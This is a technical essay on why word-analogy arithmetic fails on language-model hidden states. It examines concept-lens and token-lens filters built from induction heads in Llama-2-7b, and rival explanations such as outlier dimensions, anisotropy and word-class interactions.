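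The -ing ending adds to the distance from q to "dance", which lacks it. Let E be the squared length of the change in form that comes with -ing, and suppose this change is at right angles to d. The squared distance from q to "dance" is then D² + E. With D = 1 and E = 0.8, the squared distance from q is 1.8 to "dance" and 0 to "dancing".

Real pairs leave a remainder because "code" loses its e while "walk" loses nothing. If each word also has an independent remainder of squared length R, b is closer on average only when R exceeds half of D² + E. In this example, R must exceed 0.9, compared with 0.5 without the regular ending. Removing surface form would therefore remove something that helps with grammatical analogies.

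Feucht and colleagues report that analogies with -ing reached only about 30% accuracy on Llama-2-7b's raw hidden states, but about 80% after a transformation that brings out how words are written. If spelling dominated the raw states, accuracy there should have been higher. The raw states must contain something else that doesn't cancel, or the endings must be less regular in the vectors than in writing. One possible reason for such irregularity is that the tokenizer keeps some -ing forms whole and splits others.

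In the toy model, f can stand for any component specific to a word, such as its spelling, how common it is, its other senses or facts about one city. A low cosine between offsets therefore doesn't show that spelling is the cause. Athens has associations with ancient philosophy that Beijing doesn't share, and these would distort the parallelogram just as a different first letter would. Word2vec never receives letters, yet its offsets for encyclopedic facts have an average cosine of 0.198. If the meaning offsets were equal, F would have to be about twice D² to produce that value.

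The toy model also assumes that form is independent of meaning. In the experiment with whole words as tokens, letters were readable because spelling correlates with usage, which suggests that the assumption is only partly true. A filter that removes everything related to letters could therefore remove some meaning too.

### What the hypothesis predicts

If surface-form interference is the cause, removing surface form should raise accuracy on semantic analogies more than an arbitrary filter of the same size does. A random projection, which keeps a random selection of directions, is a suitable comparison. On average it shrinks D² and F by the same proportion, so it doesn't change whether q is closer to b or to b*. A filter aimed at surface form should reduce F more than D². The comparison also needs other targeted filters, because removing any large word-specific component would raise accuracy.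 The surface-form filter should also lower accuracy on analogies with regular endings, which a filter for idiosyncratic meanings would not do.

The wrong answers should tend to be words spelled like b or a*. Some of this would happen anyway, because related words often look alike, as "China" and "Chinese" do. A fair test would compare the wrong answers with other candidates that are equally close to b* in meaning. If the wrong answers avoided words spelled like a, that would be more specific evidence, because ordinary similarity between words would not explain why they avoid a's spelling in particular.

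Accuracy should also fall as the surface forms within each pair differ more. They differ much more in Greece : Athens :: China : Beijing than in Algeria : Algiers :: Tunisia : Tunis. If the form parts within each pair have an r of 0.5, F is effectively halved. In the toy model, this lowers F from 0.8 to 0.4, which is below the limit of 0.5, so b* is again closer than b.

A stricter test would keep the same words and change only how they are written. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four, so changing the capitalisation can be enough to change the number of tokens. The experimenters would have to check that the model still represents the altered word's meaning, for example by comparing its next-token predictions for both versions, as Busigin and Pinter did for split words. Otherwise, accuracy could drop because the change had destroyed that meaning.

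## Filtering hidden states with concept heads and token heads

Testing these predictions requires separating what a hidden state encodes about a word's meaning from what it encodes about how the word is written. Feucht and colleagues made a filter for each kind of information in Llama-2-7b, using attention heads that copy text. The meaning filter raised the accuracy of analogy arithmetic from 47% to 80%. This may mean that spelling was the obstacle, but that depends on how they chose the heads and what the filter does to a state.

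### Two kinds of copying

Language models often need to repeat earlier text. If "ax" followed "w" earlier, and "w" has just appeared again, a head can attend to the earlier "ax" and make it more likely as the next token. A head that copies this way is called a token induction head, or token head, and it works on any string, including nonsense.

Seven months before the analogy experiment, the same researchers and Eric Todd described a second kind of induction head in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*: the concept induction head, or concept head, which copies a whole word or name at once. The term "dual route" comes from research on reading, where psychologists distinguish sounding out a word from recognising it as a unit. A brain injury can damage one route and spare the other. One patient in the 1960s read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school", so he understood the words but could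 not read their individual letters.

The team found concept heads by patching, which means saving part of a model's activity in one run and inserting it into another. They tested each head in turn:

1. They wrote a prompt with a run of random tokens, a name of several tokens, a line break, the same random tokens again and the first token of the name. With "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", the prompt ends in "w", and the model can predict "ax" by copying.
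2. They made a second prompt by replacing everything before the line break with other random tokens, which left the model nothing to copy.
3. They ran the model on the first prompt and saved the head's output at the last random token, just before the final "w".
4. They ran the model on the second prompt with the saved output in the same place, and measured how much more probable "ax" became.

The team patched in the saved output one position before "w", so "ax" was two tokens ahead. A head that copied only the next token would make "w" more likely without affecting "ax". If "ax" becomes more likely, the head was probably carrying information about the whole name. The head's concept copying score is the average rise in the second token's probability over 1,024 names, which came from a collection of facts such as "Paul Chambers plays bass". To find token heads, the team replaced the name with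 random tokens and measured the probability of the first one at the patched position.

Single heads had small effects. In Llama-2-7b, the best concept head raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011 on average, about ten times as much as the next-best head. Concept heads clustered in the early-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. Heads that scored high on one kind of copying tended to score lower on the other. The team also checked whether heads would copy the second of several random tokens. In all four models studied, the largest effect for random tokens was at most a third of the largest effect for names, so concept heads do more than copy any string two tokens at a time.

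The two kinds of heads also attend to different tokens. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", which splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane". The model assembles the word at the last token, which is also where Feucht and colleagues took the states for their analogies.

The copying score alone doesn't prove that concept heads carry meaning, because it measures the probability of a token. For a name like Paul Chambers, knowing which person the text is about includes knowing how to write his name.

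### Disabling the heads

Better evidence came from disabling heads and seeing which tasks suffered. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* replaced the output of the chosen heads with their average over 1,024 ordinary documents, so the heads no longer carried information about the current text. It then tested the models on lists of ten words. In the translation task, the prompt listed ten foreign words, then the English translations of the first nine, and the model had to supply the tenth. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b.

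| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translating into English | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Giving synonyms or antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Accuracy collapses |

The model could still copy English words after either change because both kinds of head can copy them. The synonym result is weaker evidence than the translation result, since the intact model was already poor at synonyms. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b also paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied, writing "many times" instead of "in many cases".

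The strongest evidence that concept heads carry meaning comes from patching between languages. The team saved the outputs of the top concept heads while the model was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, then inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child", although the letters of the Spanish or Italian word would not help it write Chinese characters. According to Feucht, patching 80 heads produced the inserted word almost 40% of the time, close to the model's normal accuracy at translating from Japanese into Chinese. The effect peaked at about 80 heads, which was also the number at which the disabling experiment most clearly separated translation from nonsense copying.

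Concept heads and token heads are not fully separate. Disabling token heads also damaged translation in Pythia-6.9b, and disabling concept heads damaged nonsense copying in OLMo-2-7b. In Llama-2-7b, a few heads rank in the top 64 for both kinds of copying. The separation in that model was weaker for single-token words, where token heads may help to copy meaning. This matters for the analogies because many of the common words in the 2013 questions are probably single tokens.

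### From heads to a lens

An attention head's weights determine which positions it reads from, and two other matrices determine what it takes from them. In Llama-2-7b, the value matrix V reduces a state from 4,096 numbers to 128, and the output matrix O expands it back to 4,096. If a head attended only to one word, with state x, it would add OVx to the state at the current position, where OV is the head's value-output matrix.

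OV can preserve at most 128 independent directions of the original state, because everything has to pass through 128 numbers. The directions it preserves depend on what the head does. A head that copies meanings has to preserve information about meaning and can discard much of the rest.

Feucht and colleagues added up the value-output matrices of the 80 heads with the highest concept copying scores, out of 1,024 heads in the model:

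L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + ... + O₈₀V₈₀

They call this matrix the concept lens. The token lens is the same sum over the top 80 token heads. Multiplying a word's hidden state by either lens gives approximately what that lens's 80 heads would output if they all attended only to that word.

The match is only approximate because the heads come from different layers, and in the model each head is applied only to states from its own layer. The team allowed the mixture because it had worked in earlier research, possibly because the middle layers of a transformer represent information in similar ways. The formula also leaves out the normalisation that Llama applies to each state before its heads process it. The sum does not weight heads by their scores, so the best concept head contributes no more than the eightieth unless its matrices are larger.

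Despite these approximations, the concept lens brings out recognisable meanings. Llama-2-7b splits "cardinals" into "card" and "inals". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* multiplies the state at "inals" by the concept lens and looks up which vocabulary tokens the result favours. These tokens relate to sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the surrounding text. The spelling is the same each time, so the differences must come from the word's meaning in context.

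### Running the analogy test

Feucht and colleagues applied the lenses to analogies from the 14 relations of the 2013 questions and from a second collection of tasks. Each task had its own shared phrase, such as "She travelled to" for capitals, "You will have to pay in" for currencies, "Did you talk to her" for family words, and "Here is a random word in English:" for grammatical relations. The new step was to multiply each word's last-token state by a matrix L before the arithmetic.

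They compared four choices of L:

- raw: L changes nothing
- concept lens: the sum over the top 80 concept heads
- token lens: the sum over the top 80 token heads
- all heads: the sum over every attention head in the model

For comparison, they also measured how often Llama-2-7b gave the right answer when prompted with five solved examples.

Multiplying by a matrix gives the same result before or after the arithmetic:

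La* - La + Lb = L(a* - a + b) = Lq

The lens therefore changes only the distance from q to each candidate, by giving some differences between vectors more weight and others less. The three operands and q itself stay the same. A lens can help only when q differs from b*, and only if it shrinks the distance from q to b* more than it shrinks the distances from q to the wrong answers.

The candidates were all the words in the task, such as the 46 countries and capitals in the common-capital questions. Such a short list makes the test easier than the original. But the test seems to have been harder in one respect, because Feucht and colleagues must have allowed operands as answers. They mention that the wrong answers were often operands. Linzen found that when operands were allowed on the 2013 questions, word2vec vectors almost always returned one.

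The 47% accuracy on raw states is therefore better than it looks. If the team measured straight-line distance, every correct answer had to meet the condition behind the 60-degree limit, so nearly half the questions met it without any filter and at least 80% met it with the concept lens. Operand exclusion can't explain either figure.

### What the 80% refers to

Feucht and colleagues give the 80% and 47% figures right after the example of Athens and Beijing, without naming a task. On the project's website, they report a best accuracy of around 50% for raw states on countries and capitals, and describe the concept lens as comparable with prompting on the same task. These figures are therefore almost certainly results for capitals, most likely the common-capital questions, rather than averages over the 14 relations.

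The improvement on capitals doesn't extend to every relation. The table summarises the results for the relations that the team discuss individually.

| Relation | What worked best |
| --- | --- |
| Countries and capitals | Concept lens, about as accurate as prompting with five examples |
| Family words, such as uncle : aunt | Concept lens |
| Present participles, such as code : coding | Token lens, about 80% against about 30% for raw states |
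| Noun plurals, such as cow : cows | Both lenses worked |
| Verb endings, such as search : searches | Only the token lens worked |
| Adjective to adverb, comparative and superlative | Neither lens beat the sum of all heads |
| Opposites, such as likely : unlikely | No method, as the team expected for a symmetric relation |

Both relations add -s or -es in writing, but "cows" means more than one cow, while the ending of "searches" only marks agreement with the subject. The concept lens worked for the first relation but not the second, which suggests that it responds to differences in meaning rather than to a regular ending. Feucht and colleagues offer the same explanation.

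The three exceptions are harder to explain. "Bigger" differs from "big" in both meaning and spelling, so a filter that favours one kind of information might lose some of what makes this relation regular. The same explanation would cover superlatives, but not "quick" and "quickly", which mean nearly the same thing. Feucht and colleagues use "quickly" as an example of a change that the token lens handles well. The relation could still be an exception if the sum of all heads did just as well, but then there is no evidence that information from the other heads interfered with it.

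It is also somewhat unclear which direction the grammatical questions ran. Feucht and colleagues give the example coding - code + dance = dancing, which adds "-ing". In a later talk, Feucht wrote the relation as code - coding + dancing = dance, which removes it, and the word order in the 2013 data would produce this second version. Reversing the questions changed word2vec's accuracy, so the 80% for present participles may not hold in both directions.

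Without the shared phrases, accuracy was much lower on currencies, probably because a word like "real" is hard to recognise as money on its own. It was slightly higher on common capitals and on nationalities, such as Brazil : Brazilian.

For many tasks in the second collection, every method failed. Some are many-to-one relations, such as mapping a word to its first letter, which no constant offset can represent. Others, such as matching national parks to their states, may be too complex for an offset. The concept lens therefore succeeds mainly on a modest number of semantic relations, most clearly on capitals.

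### Evidence that the lenses select information

The strongest argument for the lenses is that they were not built for analogies. The team chose the heads by how well they copied names and random tokens, and set the number of heads at 80 based on translation experiments. The numbers in the concept lens all come from the model's own weights, whereas Liu and colleagues fitted their transformation of GloVe to analogies, so it could have created structure that the original vectors lacked.

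The one overlap with relations is that the highest-scoring concept head in Llama-2-7b also contributes the most to function vectors, which are internal signals that represent the task to perform. But an experiment in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* separates the two roles. Patching concept heads changed the meaning of the word the model wrote but not its language, while patching the heads behind function vectors could change the language but not the meaning. The overlapping head is also only one of the 80 heads in the lens.

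The token lens is a useful control because it is built the same way as the concept lens, from the same number of heads. Any benefit from simply multiplying by 80 value-output matrices should therefore appear with both. The concept lens did better on capitals and family words, but the token lens did better on verb forms, a reversal that a general improvement in vector quality would not produce.

The best layer for each task appears to have been chosen after the results were known, which raises the reported accuracy of every condition. Raw states had the same advantage, so this is unlikely to explain the 33-point gap. The absolute figures are less reliable, though, because someone applying the method to a new relation wouldn't know in advance which layer to use.

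The match with prompting is also less impressive than it sounds. Feucht and colleagues describe prompting with five examples as the best the model can do on a task, but a different prompt or more examples could do better. The arithmetic also has an easier job, because it only has to pick the answer from the words in the task, while a prompted model has to produce it from its whole vocabulary. Prompting does have the advantage of using five example pairs, while the arithmetic uses one.

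### What was interfering

Feucht and colleagues propose that "irrelevant information" interferes with the arithmetic, and that much of a hidden state has nothing to do with meaning. Spelling is only one example. The concept lens emphasises whatever the concept heads read and plays down everything else at once. Its success suggests that something in the rest was interfering, but does not show what it was.

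The token lens does not settle this either. It was less accurate than the concept lens on capitals, so the information it emphasises is not enough to find them, but that information may not have caused the errors in the raw states. Researchers could test this by removing from the raw states only the directions that the token lens amplifies most, then running the capital-city questions again. If surface-form interference were the main cause, accuracy should rise nearly as much as it did with the concept lens.

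The results for verb forms suggest that interference goes both ways. Raw states also did poorly on these analogies, plausibly because the differences in meaning between words like "code" and "dance" interfered. On this reading, raw states contain several kinds of information, none of them dominant, and each kind interferes with analogies about the others.

A jump in accuracy from 47% to 80% does not imply that spelling information makes up most of a raw state, or that the concept lens removes most of that information. In the toy model with a form part f, b* and b are equally close to q on average when F is half of D². This balance would produce roughly 50% accuracy with operands allowed if most errors were b. With D = 1, a filter that cut F by two fifths, from 0.5 to 0.3, would be enough to clearly favour b*.

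Operand errors don't point to spelling in particular. The same model gives the distance from q to a*, the other operand that belongs to the right class:

q - a* = b - a

If the meanings of a and b are a distance H apart, this has an expected squared length of H² + 2F. So b* beats a* on average when H² exceeds 2F, just as it beats b when D² exceeds 2F. Both conditions depend on the total size of F, which any word-specific component increases. Feucht and colleagues mention operand errors for relations such as present participles and call these errors difficult to interpret.

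The concept lens has to preserve some word-specific information, beyond shared attributes such as being a bird or a capital, because the concept heads need it to copy words. For example, to write the second token of "waxwing", a model needs information about which bird it is. The lens may still weaken idiosyncratic meanings relative to shared ones, and accuracy on analogies would improve either way.

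### Removing, amplifying or rescaling

The concept lens could improve accuracy by removing form, by amplifying meaning or by rescaling the vectors in some other way. A small invented example shows which of these possibilities the results can distinguish. Each word has three numbers, which encode whether it is a capital, where it is and its first letter:

- Greece: (0, 0, 0)
- Athens: (1, 0, 1)
- China: (0, 2, 0.5)
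- Beijing: (1, 2, -0.5)

The vectors form a perfect parallelogram in their first two coordinates but not in the third. Let q = Athens - Greece + China = (1, 2, 1.5). The table shows how far q is from the two main candidates after different transformations.

| Transformation | Distance to Beijing | Distance to China | Nearest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.00 | 1.41 | China |
| Letter × 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.04 | Beijing |
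| Capital and location × 3.33 | 2.00 | 3.48 | Beijing |
| Letter × 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | Beijing |
| Capital × 2 | 2.00 | 2.24 | Beijing |

Shrinking the letter to 0.3 of its size is the same transformation as multiplying the two meaning numbers by 3.33, apart from the overall scale. Both give the same answer to every question, whether the test uses cosine similarity or straight-line distance, because only the ratio between form and meaning affects the answer. We therefore can't tell from analogy accuracy whether a transformation suppresses form or amplifies meaning.

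Unlike setting the letter to zero, applying the concept lens doesn't permanently delete information. One head's matrix preserves at most 128 directions, but 80 heads can preserve up to 80 × 128 = 10,240, more than the 4,096 that exist. Feucht and colleagues confirmed that both lenses are full-rank, so each preserves all 4,096 directions at some strength. In principle, multiplying by the inverse matrix would recover the raw state exactly, including everything it encodes about spelling. In the talk, Feucht acknowledges that the lens therefore can't be projecting onto a true subspace, although that had been the original idea.

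In the last row of the table, doubling the number that marks capitals is enough to fix the answer, even though the letter's size relative to the location's is unchanged. The lens might work similarly, by making capitals stand out from countries. Measuring pairing consistency could test this. If the lens only separates the two classes, it should make true and shuffled pairs more parallel by about the same amount. If it reduces interference, the true pairs' parallelism should increase more.

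Another kind of rescaling adjusts each of the 4,096 entries separately, for example by standardising them so that none varies much more than the rest. This would also change which differences count, without regard to meaning or spelling. Feucht and colleagues did not compare their lenses with this kind of rescaling. The reversal between the two lenses suggests that such a general correction does not fully explain the improvement over raw states, but it could explain part of it.

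### Reducing the lens to 256 dimensions

Feucht and colleagues wondered whether the lenses act like a projection in practice, with most directions too weak to matter. Any matrix can be split into a rotation, stretches along perpendicular directions and a second rotation, and the sizes of the stretches are its singular values. The researchers kept the r largest singular values of each lens, set the rest to zero and reran the test for different values of r.

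Accuracy stayed about the same down to r = 256, so removing the other 3,840 directions neither helped nor hurt noticeably on these tasks. If the lens had left harmful information in those directions, removing them should have raised accuracy. Either the lens had already made them too weak to affect the answer, or they contained nothing harmful to begin with.

The test is weak evidence about whether the remaining 256 dimensions are semantic. The common-capital questions involve only 46 words, whose differences span at most 45 dimensions however large the space is. Even a random projection to 256 dimensions would typically change the squared distance between two of these words by only about 9%, so it would probably leave accuracy about the same. The 256 dimensions could also encode spelling, since one direction for each letter of the alphabet would take up only 26 of them.

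Feucht and colleagues also truncated the sum of all heads in the same way, with no reported loss, so a low effective rank is not specific to heads that copy meaning. According to their description of the code, they ran the rank test at the layer that was best in the "vanilla" setting, which presumably uses raw states. That layer may not be the best one for a lens.

### Missing controls and measurements

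The most important missing control is a lens made from random heads. Feucht and colleagues don't report one, and the scripts they list for the code don't include one. The sum of all heads is only a partial substitute because it contains more than twelve times as many matrices as the concept lens does, and heads with large weights may dominate it. A better comparison would use many random sets of 80 heads with the same distribution over layers as the concept heads. If some of these sets also reached 80% on capitals, the choice of concept heads would matter less than it seems.

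The team also did not measure how much spelling information the lenses remove. They could train linear probes to identify a word's first letter or its number of tokens from the states before and after each transformation. Probe accuracy alone would not be enough, because a full-rank lens preserves the information and a probe can detect even a faint signal. A more useful measure would be the ratio of the variation between words that spelling accounts for to the length of the country-to-capital offset. If surface forms interfere with the analogy arithmetic, the concept lens should lower this ratio, and accuracy should improve most on questions where the ratio falls most.

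The choice of distance measure could also affect the size of the improvement. Feucht and colleagues do not specify whether they found the nearest neighbour by cosine similarity or straight-line distance. Straight-line distance depends on the lengths of the vectors, so if they used it, the lens might have helped partly by making those lengths more even. Running the raw condition with both measures would show how much of the improvement this explains.

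All the analogy results come from Llama-2-7b, although *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* identifies concept heads in three other models. Pythia-6.9b would be a particularly useful comparison because its concept and token heads seem less specialised. If the lenses work by separating meaning from form, they should improve analogies less in Pythia than in Llama-2-7b. An equally large improvement would suggest that the lenses help for some other reason.

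## Dominant dimensions and word-specific meaning as rival causes

Two causes other than spelling could explain the poor results on raw states. A few entries of a hidden state may be so large that they alone determine which word lies nearest to q. Or a model's representation of a word in a given role may not be simply the sum of a word vector and a role vector, in which case offsets would differ even between words whose written form never changes. Either could lower raw accuracy to the 47% that Feucht and colleagues report, and the concept lens could improve accuracy by reducing either.

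### A vector that all words share

Anisotropy, as Ethayarajh defined it in 2019, is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen tokens. A value near 0 means the vectors point in all directions, and a value near 1 means they point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated words have high cosine similarity. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) reported values of 0.10 for GloVe and 0.13 for word2vec, but 0.89 for the last layer of GPT-2 and 0.98 for one layer of XLNet, another transformer.

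The simplest way to produce high anisotropy is to add the same long vector s to every word, so that each word's state is s + x. As in the toy model of interference, the shared part cancels from q - b* and leaves the straight-line distance unchanged. The cosine does change, because s adds |s|² to the dot product of q with every candidate. Write x_q for x_a* - x_a + x_b. When s is much longer than the other parts, the cosine between q and a candidate c is approximately

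1 - |x_q - x_c|² / (2|s|²)

where the difference counts only directions at right angles to s. Every candidate scores close to 1, but the one with the smallest difference still comes first. A long shared vector therefore does little harm to the ranking. It matters more if the program scales each word's vector to length 1 before the arithmetic, since that shrinks s by a different factor for each word and the copies no longer cancel exactly.

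### One large entry that varies

A large entry is more likely to distort the ranking when it differs from word to word. In the invented example below, the first number marks capital cities, the second gives location, and the third is unrelated to either.

| Word | Capital | Location | Unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greece | 0 | 0 | -9 |
| Athens | 1 | 0 | -7 |
| China | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Beijing | 1 | 2 | -1 |
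| Japan | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Tokyo | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The first two numbers form a perfect parallelogram, and q = Athens - Greece + China = (1, 2, 2). The next table gives the cosine between q and three candidates after each treatment. Centring subtracts the average vector of the six words, and standardising also divides each entry by its standard deviation.

| Treatment | Beijing | Tokyo | Japan | Nearest |
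| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third number left out | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 | Beijing |
| Third number set to 10 for every word | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.991 | Beijing |
| None | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.84 | Tokyo |
| Centring | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.98 | Japan |
| Standardising | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.06 | Beijing |

When the third number is 10 for every word, all the cosines move towards 1 but the answer doesn't change. The varying third number produces a wrong answer, and centring doesn't correct it because the variation remains. Standardising does correct it in this example, although the third number still has as much weight as each of the other two. In a real state with thousands of entries, one standardised entry would have almost no influence.

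This kind of interference should also produce different mistakes than spelling spread over many dimensions would. In the toy model, confining the random part to one dimension instead of 100 raises the chance that a given wrong word beats b* from about 1% to about 31%. Operand exclusion would then hide fewer failures.

### Dominant entries in real models

Timkey and van Schijndel looked for such entries in GPT-2, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT), whose states all have 768 entries. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per entry, so they could measure each entry's contribution and average it over 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In GPT-2's last layer, three entries supplied 97% of the average cosine. In XLNet's eleventh layer, a single entry supplied more than 99%. The largest contribution from any single entry was 3% in word2vec and about 10% in GloVe.

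An entry could contribute that much harmlessly, just by being large and constant. To test this, the researchers deleted the top entries and compared the new cosines with the old ones. When they deleted one entry from BERT's eleventh layer, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones, so that entry had largely determined which tokens appeared similar. When they did the same for word2vec, the new cosines explained 99.8%. The transformers' earliest layers mostly behaved like word2vec, and the problem grew towards the final layers.

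These entries responded strongly to full stops and to the first token of a text. Setting these entries to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet.

The study then compared several remedies by how well the resulting cosines matched people's ratings of word similarity. These included centring, standardising, and all-but-the-top, which centres the vectors and removes the directions with the most variation, in this case seven. Standardising was the most reliable, improving the match everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring alone didn't help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant entries vary most, as they do in the invented example.

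After standardisation, the last layers matched human similarity ratings about as well as the middle layers did. Some of GPT-2's failures on the 2013 analogy questions, where its last layer scored 2.0%, may therefore come from a few dominant dimensions rather than a lack of semantic information. The same may be true of some last-layer failures in Llama 3 and Mistral, though this is less certain. But Timkey and van Schijndel tested similarity between two words, and an analogy combines the errors in four word vectors.

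Their models are now old, and the entries may have a different role in newer ones. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the last layers of eight more recent models, using 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They counted an entry as an outlier if its value was among the most extreme 1% in the layer for at least half the passages. Llama 3 8B had 12 outliers and Mistral 7B had 28, out of about 4,000 entries each.

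Setting Llama 3's 12 outliers to zero cut its accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.2% to 41.8%. Doing the same to 12 random entries made almost no difference. With only the outliers kept, the model predicted little besides common tokens such as "in" and "and". The outliers seem to raise the probability of frequent words, so they matter to the output, unlike those in GPT-2 and XLNet.

In an analogy test on the last layer, the outlier dimensions could reflect how strongly the model expects a common word after "Athens" or "China", which has little to do with capitals. However, most of them were not outliers in earlier layers, so they are less likely to explain failures in the middle of a model. The criterion for outliers also does not distinguish large, steady entries from large, variable ones, and only the variable ones would distort the analogy much.

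### Whitening and the choice of angles

Standardising treats each entry separately, but a dominant direction can run diagonally across many entries. Whitening deals with this case too. It replaces each vector x with

Σ^(-1/2) (x - μ)

where μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Afterwards every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated.

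*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reports that whitening raised the correlation with human ratings of word similarity for GPT-2, RoBERTa and BERT. The gains for RoBERTa and BERT were between 0.054 and 0.191. For word2vec, which has little anisotropy to remove, the correlations rose or fell by at most 0.027. Whitening made BERT slightly worse on a test of sentence similarity. It gives low-variance directions as much influence as high-variance ones, so it can amplify noise as well as meaning.

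A theoretical argument also supports a form of whitening. A model's predictions stay the same if all the token vectors γ(y) are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the final hidden states λ(x) by its inverse transpose. The training objective therefore doesn't favor one set of angles between token vectors over another. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent.

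Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a rule for choosing the angles. Concepts that can vary freely of each other should be at right angles. Gender and language are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of male or female and English or French. A product of vectors with this property is a causal inner product. To find one, they assumed that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. The version they used is

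⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. This equals the ordinary dot product after whitening the token vectors, the form in which *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) presents it. The assumption doesn't pick out a single formula. It leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without claiming a reason to prefer that choice.

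"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts, such as country to capital (15 pairs), on Llama-2-7b's token vectors, using only single-token words. For nearly every concept, the offset of one pair aligned much better with the average offset of the other pairs than the offsets of random pairs did. The clear exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as a bus and its seats.

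In Llama-2-7b, the ordinary dot product worked almost as well as the causal product, placing most independent concepts close to right angles. It did worst on the direction from common to rare words, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts under the ordinary product but not under the causal one. In Gemma 2B, the ordinary product failed much more generally. This suggests that distorted angles are a smaller problem in Llama-2-7b than in some other models, and that word frequency is a plausible source of any distortion there.

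However, this evidence applies to token vectors, and the analogy experiments used hidden states. Park and colleagues leave the middle layers for future work. Final hidden states transform inversely to token vectors, so the matching step is to multiply them by Cov(γ)^(1/2), where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors, rather than to whiten them with their own covariance.

The right angles may also be less informative than they look. The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016, so one would expect near-right angles between concepts with no particular structure.

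No published work appears to compare centring, standardising or whitening with the concept lens on analogies, so one of these routine corrections might bring raw states close to the lens's 80% on capitals.

### When a word and its class do not simply add

The second rival explanation is that the parts of a representation may not add up. Sometimes they do so almost perfectly. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), networks trained on artificial sequences of digits solved 99.2% of analogies such as (2 1 7) - (3 1 0) + (3 5 0) = (2 5 7). In those sequences, any digit can go with any other and means the same thing wherever it appears. Words are less independent. "Walk" as a verb has a broad range of uses, while "a walk" is usually a short trip for pleasure, and "run" doesn't change in quite the same way from verb to noun.

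Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how much of a representation belongs to such combinations. They took English sentences with grammatical labels and collected words that occur at least ten times in each of two classes. There were 78 words that serve as both noun and verb, and 49 nouns that serve as both subject and object. The team averaged the hidden states of each word in each class and split the average into four parts:

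state(word, class) = mean + item(word) + class(class) + interaction(word, class)

The mean is the same for every combination of word and class. The item part is what "walk" has in both uses, and the class part is what all verbs in the sample have in common. The interaction is the remainder, which is specific to "walk" as a verb.

Any noise in the averages would end up in this remainder. The team therefore divided each word's occurrences into two halves, estimated each part from each half, and measured its size as the dot product of the two estimates. Noise that differs between the halves cancels on average. In simulations with no interaction, the measured size was close to zero.

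For an analogy such as walk (noun) : walk (verb) :: run (noun) : run (verb), everything except the interaction cancels:

q - b* = interaction(walk, verb) - interaction(walk, noun) + interaction(run, noun) - interaction(run, verb)

The interaction is therefore exactly what keeps the four states from forming a parallelogram. With only two classes, the calculation can go further. The two class vectors are opposites, and so are a word's two interaction vectors, so the offset for "walk" is twice the sum of the verb part and its own interaction. Let K be the average squared length of the class part and G that of the interaction. If the interactions of different words are unrelated, the typical cosine between two words' offsets is

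K / (K + G)

This meets the 60-degree condition, a cosine above 1/2, only when K is greater than G.

Houghton and colleagues did not test analogies, but the shares they report are enough to calculate this cosine. They used three sizes of Pythia and three of OPT-BabyLM, a family trained on much less text, of the kind a child might encounter. The table gives the class and interaction shares at the last hidden layer. The item share is the remaining 66 to 84% for part of speech and 83 to 90% for grammatical role.

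| Model | Noun/verb: class | Noun/verb: interaction | Implied cosine | Subject/object: class | Subject/object: interaction | Implied cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BabyLM 125M | 6.9% | 9.9% | 0.41 | 5.0% | 4.7% | 0.52 |
| BabyLM 350M | 6.4% | 12.6% | 0.34 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 0.45 |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 4.9% | 10.8% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 6.7% | 0.37 |
| Pythia 160M | 7.7% | 23.5% | 0.25 | 7.8% | 9.4% | 0.45 |
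| Pythia 410M | 9.5% | 24.8% | 0.28 | 7.4% | 8.8% | 0.46 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 8.4% | 24.6% | 0.25 | 7.8% | 9.4% | 0.45 |

For part of speech, the interaction is larger than the class part in all six models. If the operands were allowed as answers, arithmetic on these states would usually return the starting word. Grammatical role comes closer to the limit, but only the smallest BabyLM model crosses it.

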